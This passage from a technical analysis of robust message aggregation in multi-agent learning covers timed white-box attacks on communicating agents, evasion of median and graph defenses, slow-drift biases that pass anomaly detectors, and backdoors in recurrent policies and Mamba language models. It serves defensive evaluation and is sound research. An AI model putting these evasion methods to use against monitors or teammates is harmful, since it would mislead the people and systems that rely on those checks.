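The aggregate moves by the same amount each time, but the loss ranges from nothing to 5.0. (The last column assumes that the values at the honest distance are correct.)

For vectors, let g be the best action's lead over another action, and let w be the gradient of that lead with respect to the aggregate. If the lead changes roughly linearly, an error of length E can reverse the order only if

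$$E \ge \frac{g}{\lVert w\rVert} .$$

This ratio, the decision margin, is 0.05, 2.5 and about 0.083 in the three situations. The median's κ guarantees only that the error is below about 0.56, so it protects the decision only in the second situation. *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* similarly observes that a small error in reconstructing a lost message does not guarantee a small deviation later on, so Herald's training penalizes both the error and the deviation.

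Changing the policy's choice takes the smallest shift in the aggregate when two actions are nearly tied, but the change does little harm because both actions are almost equally good. A white-box attacker can do more harm by waiting for moments when one action is much better and the policy is also very sensitive to the aggregate.

### The right moment to attack

Standen and colleagues tested this kind of attacker on a traffic task with four junctions and up to 20 cars that can only go or stop. The cars in one team shared their raw observations, while those in the other used a method called RIAL to choose from four fixed symbols. The attacker changed the messages reaching one car at a time and could choose the car and the time step.

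The table gives the number of collisions per run when the attacker acted at about half of all time steps. The weighted and maximum losses are new in this work. The weighted loss makes an action more likely the worse it is, while the maximum loss promotes only the worst action. The other two attacks use older timing rules and a loss that only makes the original action less likely.

| Attack | Collisions, shared observations | Attacked actions that changed | Collisions, four symbols |
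|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | – | 0.16 |
| Weighted loss | 17.29 | 99% | 0.17 |
| Maximum loss | 18.03 | 99% | 0.11 |
| Strikes when action values differ most | 15.23 | 96% | 0.17 |
| Strikes when the ratio of action values is high | 0.16 | 100% | 0.41 |

The last attack changed every action it targeted in the observation-sharing team but caused almost no extra collisions. With only two actions available, each attack forces the same alternative, so the difference between attacks must come mainly from when the attacker acts and whom it targets.

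The choice of loss also affects timing, because under Standen and colleagues' own rule the attacker strikes when the gradient of the loss is large. Let p be the probability that a softmax over the action values gives to the preferred action. With two actions, the gradient of the older loss is proportional to 1 − p, and that of the weighted loss to p. For a clear choice with p = 0.99, the weighted loss has a gradient 99 times as large. The attacker therefore tends to strike at near ties when using the older loss, but at decisions that matter when using the weighted one. This probably explains why, under the same distance limit, the team's reward fell from −28.2 to only −31.7 with the older loss but to −210.6 with the weighted one.

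However, the action values are not always correct. In a navigation game, several attacks applied at a quarter of the time steps raised the observation-sharing team's reward from 1.56 to about 2.0. Standen and colleagues conclude that their assumption that agents are well trained does not always hold.

In the traffic task, the attacks rarely changed the actions of the team with four symbols, and its worst result under any attack was 0.67 collisions. But the attacker could move a message by a distance of at most 1. Each symbol is a pair of numbers, each either 1 or −1, so neighboring symbols are 2 apart and the attacker could get at most halfway to the next one. A hijacked teammate could send a different valid symbol. Short symbols also helped less in the navigation game, where attacks on three quarters of the time steps cut the symbol team's reward from 0.68 to about 0.1.

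Neither team had a robust aggregator or any other defense, so the collisions measure how much damage a well-timed attack can do, but not how much of it a median would prevent.

### When a zero gradient looks like safety

A gradient-based attack stops if the gradient is zero. A median passes a gradient only to the sender with the middle value, so a small change to any other message doesn't affect the output, though a larger one may.

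Suppose the two hijacked teammates in the running example would honestly have reported 4.75 and 4.85. The nine reports in order are then 4.7, 4.75, 4.8, 4.85, 4.9, 5.0, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.3, and the median is 4.9. Neither hijacked teammate holds the middle value, so the median's gradient with respect to each of their reports is zero, and a gradient-based attack leaves both reports unchanged. But if each can change its report by up to 0.5, they can send 5.25 and 5.35, which raises the median to 5.1. A car that brakes when the median is below 5.05 would then fail to brake. An evaluator who relied on the gradient would miss this attack and record a perfect defense.

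Unusable gradients have misled researchers before. According to *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke seven of nine defenses by getting around the unusable gradients that the defenses implicitly relied on. Trimmed means and penalties that give distant messages zero weight have the same problem as medians.

Evaluators can search for an attack using a smooth approximation of the median, such as a soft median, which usually gives every message a nonzero gradient. They then pass the resulting messages through the real median to measure the damage. A soft median's output can fall when an extreme value rises, which can mislead the search, so evaluators should start it from several different points.

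Against a median, the attacker needs only the gradient of the policy with respect to the aggregate and doesn't have to differentiate through the median itself. If the attacker controls two of nine senders, the median of each entry can take any value between the third and fifth honest values, and the attacker can set it exactly by sending the desired value from both. The attacker searches the range of possible aggregates for the most harmful one and sends that vector twice. Every entry of the false message then lies near the middle of the honest values, so the message looks ordinary. The attacker must know the honest messages, and the distance limit must be loose enough to allow the chosen vector.

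Other attacks need no gradient through the defense. An attacker can try many messages and keep the most damaging one, or use reinforcement learning on the team's results. Xue and colleagues used a learned attacker to test a filter that detects suspicious messages and reconstructs them. In two versions of a predator-prey game, the attacker lowered returns by 40% and 33% for a team that averaged its messages. The filter brought returns back close to normal. But when the researchers froze the filter and trained the attacker again, returns fell by about 30% and 20%.

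They then trained the filter against a growing collection of attackers, each of which had learned to exploit the filters before it. In the harder version, the team's expected return under attack was 35.4, compared with 31.9 for a filter trained the ordinary way. In the easier version, it rose only from 40.7 to 41.8. A learned attacker can plan over a whole run, but its training may fail, so a weak attack doesn't prove that the defense is strong.

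### Graph defenses under adapted attacks

Graph networks provide the broadest evidence on how much robustness is lost when the attacker knows the defense. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues) sorted 49 published defenses into categories and selected seven that covered the main approaches, before running any experiments. The attackers knew each network, its parameters, its data and its defense. They could add or remove links in two citation networks, either to lower accuracy across the whole test set or to make the network misclassify individual papers. Some attacks altered the graph before training and others afterward.

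The researchers compared these adapted attacks with the usual test, in which an evaluator computes an attack on an undefended network and reuses it on the defended one. They also tuned most of the defenses, and the undefended network, to resist attacks better without losing accuracy on clean data. They measured robustness by combining accuracy under attacks of many sizes.

Adapting the attacks lowered measured robustness by 40% on average. Almost half of the defenses did worse than the undefended network, and most of the others made little difference. Only the soft median and GRAND, which trains on randomly altered copies of the data, kept a clear benefit in some settings, and that benefit was smaller than their designers had reported.

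The soft median required a special attack because it measures distances only to a node's existing neighbors. Without a gradient for a missing link, an attacker can't tell whether adding it would help. During the search, the researchers computed distances to all nodes and switched off a step that kept only the strongest links. They also started from changes that had already worked against another network. They then restored the complete defense and measured its accuracy on the altered graph. Geisler and colleagues had already run some attacks directly against the soft median, but the new ones lowered its measured robustness further.

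When attackers targeted a single paper, they tended to link it to papers with more similar features than they did against an undefended network, probably because the soft median would have discounted very different ones. These links resemble the stealthy messages that work against a median, but here the attackers found them by optimizing against the defense.

Hou and colleagues repeated this kind of test on single papers in the Cora-ML citation network. The table gives the percentage of papers that each model still classified correctly. Attack size is the number of links changed divided by the number the paper originally had.

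| Network | No attack | 50% | 100% | 150% | 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82.7 | 12.0 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Soft median | 80.0 | 62.7 | 46.7 | 8.0 | 8.7 |
| Ignores all links | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 |

The soft median protected against the smaller attacks but lost most of that protection between attack sizes of 100% and 150%. At 100%, an attacker that only adds links can give a paper as many false direct neighbors as true ones, which is about where any median should break down. But a network that ignored all links was already more accurate than the soft median at 50%.

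A malicious teammate has more freedom than these attackers in one respect, because it can write any message, while they could choose which existing papers to link but could not write a new feature vector.

### Herald's white-box test

In the StarCraft test of Herald, the white-box attacker used the gradient to estimate which changes to a message's 33 fields would push the receiver's policy furthest from its original action. It then applied at most 10, 20 or 30 of those changes. *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* calls this an idealized attack because it requires access to the messages the receiver got and the internal state of its Herald module.

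The number of changed fields is a poor predictor of harm. Ten changes seriously hurt the team when the attacker used gradients to choose them, but ten random changes sometimes did no harm.

Herald's verifier helped restore the win rate even when an attacker hijacked whole agents, although its training had not included hijacked agents. But it had been trained on this type of attack, which targeted only the policy's action. An attacker adapted to Herald would look for the message that changes the action most while keeping its trust score above the acceptance threshold. The result shows that the verifier can recognize a known attack, but not that it can withstand an attacker who tries to evade it.

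### A fair test of a message aggregator

A fair test would start with three teams, all tuned with equal care: one trained with the robust aggregator, one trained with the mean, and one trained without messages. The robust aggregator has failed if its team does worse under attack than the team without messages. The team without messages also helps detect a team that seems robust only because it ignores messages. Standen and colleagues' four-symbol team needs this comparison before anyone can credit its low collision count to the symbols.

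The attacker should control whole senders, including the keys they write if the receiver uses attention. It should know the aggregator and the policy, and it should aim to lower the team's reward over the whole run, since the traffic results show that counting changed actions is not enough. The choice of loss and timing can matter a lot, so the evaluator should try several of each, along with smooth stand-ins for the aggregator and at least one gradient-free method.

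At each setting, the aggregator should be judged by the strongest attack found. The number of malicious senders should range from zero to more than the designer assumed, and the limit on each message from very tight to none. A larger budget can't make the best possible attack weaker, because the attacker can leave part of it unused. If the team does better when the attacker has more freedom, the search has probably missed a stronger attack. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* avoids this error by also counting every attack found for a small budget at larger budgets.

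Chance can hide real differences between aggregators, so each one should be tested many times from the same starting conditions. The Herald experiments used the same 1,000 episodes for each method. Testing several independently trained teams would be better still, because separate training runs can produce quite different message codes.

Even a careful attack gives only an upper limit on robustness, since a stronger one may exist. If the aggregator is a median, an evaluator who knows the honest messages can also compute the range of values that f malicious senders could produce in each entry of the median. If the policy would choose the same action for every aggregate within those ranges, no attack by f senders can change that decision. Checking this exactly is difficult for a large neural network, but the evaluator can pass the ranges through the network layer by layer to get a conservative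 answer. The result covers a single decision and takes the receiver's recurrent state as given, although earlier false messages may have altered it.

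## Small biases that build up in a receiver's memory

The guarantees for medians, trimmed means and clipping limit the error in the aggregate at one time step. But a receiver with a recurrent state also acts on what it stored earlier. An error too small to change any single decision may still do harm if it points the same way at every step. The amount of harm depends on how the receiver updates its memory.

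### Leaky averages, sums and gates

Suppose the attackers raise the median by 0.1 at every step, which is the most that two malicious teammates can do in the running example. Let $c_t$ be the aggregate at step t and $h_t$ the receiver's memory. A leaky average keeps a share λ of the old memory and fills the rest with the new aggregate:

$$h_t=\lambda h_{t-1}+(1-\lambda)\,c_t .$$

After t steps, a constant bias b has shifted this memory by $b(1-\lambda^t)$, which levels off at b. If the memory is a plain sum, $h_t=h_{t-1}+c_t$, the shift is bt and keeps growing. In a leaky sum, $h_t=\lambda h_{t-1}+c_t$, the shift levels off at a larger value, b/(1 − λ). The table shows the error in each kind of memory for b = 0.1.

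| Memory | After 1 step | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky average, λ = 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.065 | 0.099 | 0.1 |
| Leaky average, λ = 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.039 | 0.1 |
| Leaky sum, λ = 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| Leaky sum, λ = 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 3.95 | 10 |
| Plain sum | 0.10 | 1.00 | 5.00 | None |

A receiver must add messages together when they describe changes. If each report gives the distance an object has moved since the last step, the receiver sums the reports to find the object's position. If the object moves 5.0 per step and every report is 0.1 too high, then after 50 steps the object has moved 250 but the receiver's estimate is 255. Independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 would partly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 0.7.

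A gated network computes the share λ itself and can base it on the incoming messages. Suppose a scout once reported a hazard as 1, the receiver stored it in a leaky average, and every later message has 0 in that entry. With λ = 0.99, 61% of the warning is left after 50 steps. A gate typically computes λ as $1/(1+e^{-x})$, where x is a weighted sum, and λ = 0.99 corresponds to x ≈ 4.6. If the attackers shift 64 other entries of the aggregate by 0.2 each, with signs chosen to match the gate's weights, they can lower x by up to 1.6 (for weights whose squares add up to 1). That reduces λ to 0.95, and only 9% of the warning is left after 50 steps. With the signs reversed, λ rises to 0.998, and a false warning keeps 90% of its strength over the same 50 steps. In either case, the attackers don't have to change the hazard entry after the first report.

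### Evidence from recurrent networks

Attackers can make some trained networks forget. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) studied language models that compress everything they have read into a fixed-size memory, and found that certain short phrases irreversibly overwrote information in it. One large model that combines Mamba layers with attention collapsed on an information retrieval test, while models that use only attention did not. According to *CLASP* (2026), the phrase makes the values in memory shrink exponentially over a few steps, so the model loses whatever it stored earlier.

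Herald, the add-on that predicts lost messages and screens false ones, tracks the team with a later version of Mamba, in which the share of memory kept also depends on the input. *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* warns that accepting a false message distorts how the receiver interprets later ones, so Herald checks messages before they enter the tracker. The paper tested no attacks that drifted slowly or targeted the memory.

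Research on backdoors shows that a recurrent policy can act on an input long after the input has ended. In *BACKDOORL* (2021), an opponent's unusual movements trigger a hidden behavior in an agent with an LSTM, a gated recurrent network, and the agent must continue the behavior after the movements stop. The paper notes that an LSTM's memory fades gradually and lasts hundreds of steps at most, so the attacker wants the victim to fail quickly. *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models* (2019) found memory cells that stayed outside their normal range long after a trigger, but only in the backdoored agent. In *TrojanWorld* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the trigger was a colored ball, and agents that plan with a learned model of their environment could keep taking the attacker's chosen action after the ball disappeared.

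In all three cases the attacker had trained the weakness into the network. The results therefore show that memory can carry an attack forward, but they don't show that small biases build up in an honestly trained team. No published experiment seems to have tested for this build-up directly. Standen and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they knew of no earlier work even on when to attack a multi-agent learner.

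### How far attackers can drag a clipping reference

Centered clipping has a memory of its own when it uses the previous aggregate as its reference. Suppose all n − f honest messages equal x and lie within τ of the reference v, so that clipping leaves them intact. Each malicious message contributes a clipped difference $u_i$ of length at most τ, and the new aggregate v′ satisfies

$$v'-x=\frac fn\,(v-x)+\frac1n\sum_{i\notin H}u_i .$$

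The honest messages remove all but a share f/n of the old error, and the attackers add at most fτ/n. If E is the length of the error, then

$$E'\le\frac fn\,(E+\tau),$$

and repeated attacks bring E no higher than the point where both sides are equal, which is

$$E=\frac{f\tau}{n-f}.$$

With ten messages, two of them malicious, the error is at most 0.2τ after one step, 0.24τ after two and 0.248τ after three, and it never exceeds 0.25τ. The same limit holds when honest messages differ from each other, as long as their average stays constant and clipping shortens none of them, with the error measured from that average. The limit applies only to the aggregate at each step, and a policy that sums the aggregates would be off by about 12.4τ after 50 steps.

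The limit loosens if the honest value moves. Let it move by δ per step while the attackers pull the other way. The error then levels off at f(τ + δ)/(n − f), provided that the honest messages still fall within the radius, which requires

$$\delta\le\frac{n-2f}{n}\,\tau .$$

When two of ten messages are malicious and the honest value moves faster than 0.6τ per step, clipping shortens the honest messages too. The eight honest messages then pull the reference forward by τ/10 each, the two malicious ones pull it back by τ/10 each, and it advances by only 0.6τ per step. If the honest value moves by 0.7τ per step, the reference would keep up without attackers, but with them it falls a further 0.1τ behind each step and lags by 5.2τ after 50 steps.

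Disagreement among honest teammates is worse, because their pulls may no longer hold the reference in place. Suppose four honest teammates always report −5 and four always report 5, with τ = 1 and a starting reference of 0. Clipping reduces each honest pull to 1, so the two groups cancel out. Two malicious teammates who keep reporting 5 then move the reference by 0.2 per step. It reaches 4 after 20 steps and settles at 4.33, although the honest average is 0 and the limit would be 0.25 if the honest teammates agreed. After one step, clipping has an error of 0.2, against 1 for the mean and 5 for the median. After 50 steps, its error is 4.33, far worse than the mean's and close to the median's.

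### Attacks coupled across training rounds

Karimireddy and colleagues studied the same kind of buildup in distributed training, where the model's parameters accumulate the aggregates from all rounds. They proved that some error remains, however long training runs, for every rule whose result stays the same if the workers swap their gradients in any round. These rules include the median, the trimmed mean and Krum.

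The proof compares two situations. In the first, every worker is honest, but a worker's random sample of data occasionally produces a very large gradient, and these rare gradients help determine where the best solution lies. In the second, the honest gradients are never large, and malicious workers forge the large ones. With probability at least one half, the server receives the same collection of gradients in every round of both situations, so it must get at least one of them wrong. The resulting error in the loss is of the order of

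$$\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu},$$

where δ is the malicious share, σ² limits the variance of an honest gradient and μ measures how sharply the loss curves upward. The theorem needs δn ≥ 4(1 + log t) for t rounds, or about 20 malicious workers for 50 rounds, so it doesn't formally cover a team of ten.

The two situations differ only in whether the large gradients come from different workers at different times, as honest ones do, or repeatedly from the same few, as forged ones do. A server can use this difference only if it remembers what each worker sent. Remembering the previous aggregate is not enough, and centered clipping on its own also fails. A receiver fails too if its recurrent state gets only a symmetric aggregate, which doesn't record which teammate sent what. Even a record of each sender doesn't help if the attacker can control a different set of senders in every round, because the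 theorem then applies to all algorithms.

In the experiments, 25 workers trained a network to classify color photographs. When five of them used the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, every robust rule, including centered clipping, lost considerable accuracy. Özfatura and colleagues later showed that the attack depends on shifting in nearly the same direction each round. The average cosine similarity between shifts in consecutive rounds was 0.94. When the researchers reversed the sign of the shift every other round without changing its size, training with the trimmed mean converged normally.

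### Why momentum helps, and when it doesn't

The remedy from Karimireddy and colleagues is for each worker to send its momentum instead of its latest gradient $g_{i,t}$:

$$m_{i,t}=\beta\,m_{i,t-1}+(1-\beta)\,g_{i,t}.$$

The noise in honest messages is independent from round to round, so it largely cancels in this average, while a constant malicious shift stays the same size and begins to stand out. With a suitable robust rule, momentum lets the error shrink toward zero as training continues, despite attackers. In the photograph test, momentum generally improved every rule, and centered clipping with momentum performed almost as well as training without attackers.

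A receiver could do something similar by keeping a running average of each teammate's messages and aggregating those averages. If the noise is independent at each step, averaging multiplies its standard deviation by $\sqrt{(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)}$. The table starts from noise of 0.2, as in the running example. The third column adds lasting differences, with a standard deviation of 1, between teammates because each watches a different place.

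| β | Honest spread, same view | Honest spread, different views | Steps until a new report has half its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 1.02 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.046 | 1.00 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 0.014 | 1.00 | 69 |

When teammates share a view, a constant shift of 0.2 equals one standard deviation of the honest messages, and averaging with β = 0.9 raises it to more than four. When their views differ, the same shift is about a fifth of a standard deviation with or without averaging. This is because an honest teammate that always watches another room deviates as steadily as a liar does, so averaging preserves both deviations.

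Averaging also delays new information. With β = 0.9, a scout's warning enters at a tenth of its strength and takes seven steps to reach half, which may be too long for a car approaching a blocked road. Momentum can also help attackers by making consecutive shifts more similar. In the test by Özfatura and colleagues, this similarity rose from 0.94 to 0.999 at β = 0.99.

### Slow drift in state estimators

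Control engineers have studied slow-drift attacks on memory in more detail. A Kalman filter keeps an estimate of a system's state, such as a vehicle's position. At each step it predicts the next sensor reading and corrects its estimate by a fraction K of the residual, the difference between the reading and the prediction. A detector raises an alarm if the residuals are too large.

Jovanov and Pajic (2017), in *Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, derive how false readings change the estimation error and the residual. Call these changes Δe and Δz. For a single number that the sensor measures directly, their two equations combine into

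$$\Delta e_{k+1}=A\,\Delta e_k-K\,\Delta z_{k+1},$$

where A is the factor by which the state carries over from one step to the next. Suppose K is 0.2, normal residuals have a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker shifts every residual by 0.5. Each step then adds 0.1 to the error. If A is 0.9, the error levels off at 1.0. If A is 1, as for the position of a stationary object, it reaches 5.0 after 50 steps and keeps growing. If A is 1.1, it reaches 116.

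With A = 1, this filter is a leaky average of its readings, so a constant false offset of 0.5 could never shift the estimate by more than 0.5. The attacker can shift it further by increasing the offset along with the estimate, from 0.5 at the first step to 5.4 at the fiftieth. The residual doesn't reveal this because the detector compares each reading with a prediction that the attacker has already moved. Unlike a check against only the receiver's own history, a median over a mostly honest team that observes the same object would stop the attack, because the honest reports from the current step limit the result no matter where the memory has drifted.

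*The Vulnerability of Cyber-Physical System under Stealthy Attacks* (2020) calls a linear system vulnerable if a stealthy attack can make its error as large as the attacker likes. The attacker may not need a model of the system. *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses normal driving data to set the size of the false signal. The vehicle's true state drifts while the detector's false-alarm rate stays at the level its designers set.

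Slow drift can also go undetected in learned agents. Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, added a steadily growing error to the velocity readings of four simulated robots, while a separate network predicted each observation and alarms monitored its prediction errors. Detection rose from almost 0% to almost 100% over a narrow range of drift rates, and slower drift went unnoticed. With a drift of 0.05 per step, a single-legged hopper fell before any alarm, an average of 25 steps after the drift began, though it often fell even with almost no drift. The alarm needed about 50 steps of data. The errors affected the robots' own sensors rather than messages, and the predicting network had no recurrent memory, so the experiment is better evidence of the general danger than of any particular number for teams.

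### Resets, forgetting and outside checks

Clearing the memory at regular intervals limits how long a bias can build up. If a receiver resets a plain sum every ten steps, a bias of 0.1 per step causes an error of at most 1.0, compared with 5.0 after 50 steps without resets. But a reset also deletes genuine warnings, and a receiver that tracks a position needs a new starting point. If the receiver gets that starting point from its teammates, the attackers can bias its estimate again.

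Gradual forgetting involves the same tradeoff. In a leaky sum, lowering λ from 0.99 to 0.9 cuts the largest error from 10 to 1, but it leaves only 0.5% of an old warning after 50 steps instead of 61%. Fixing λ at least prevents messages from changing how much the receiver remembers. Some teams need a longer memory, however. In Herald's tests, 90% of messages were lost, and runs of consecutive losses averaged ten steps. One version of Herald replaced the recurrent tracker with attention over the last 128 steps, which would exclude any older lie. Without attackers, this version won 53.4% of games in the main scenario, compared with 52.5% for the standard version, but needed about 20 times as much computation per step.

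Limiting how much the memory can change in one step helps against sudden lies but does little against slow ones, because a limit of 0.5 never affects a bias of 0.1. The limit also slows the memory's recovery, just as clipping kept the reference from catching up with a fast-moving honest value.

Occasional trustworthy readings limit the accumulated error more effectively. Jovanov and Pajic let the filter authenticate only some sensor messages and assume that the attacker knows which ones. If every tenth reading is genuine in the example with A = 1, the attacker can't adjust that reading, so the residual shows the whole accumulated error. To keep the residual shift within 0.5, the attacker must bring the error down to 0.5 beforehand, and the error can reach at most 0.9 in between. In three automotive case studies, authenticating fewer than 10% of messages was enough for satisfactory control.

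Authentication doesn't help against a hijacked teammate, which can sign false messages, but a receiver's own observations can serve the same purpose, as they do in Herald's verifier. The receiver should also use them to correct its memory directly, since an alarm may come too late, as it did for the hopping robot. It can correct only what it can see for itself. In the traffic task, a car can correct its memory of a car next to it but still depends on its teammates for information about the far side of the junction.
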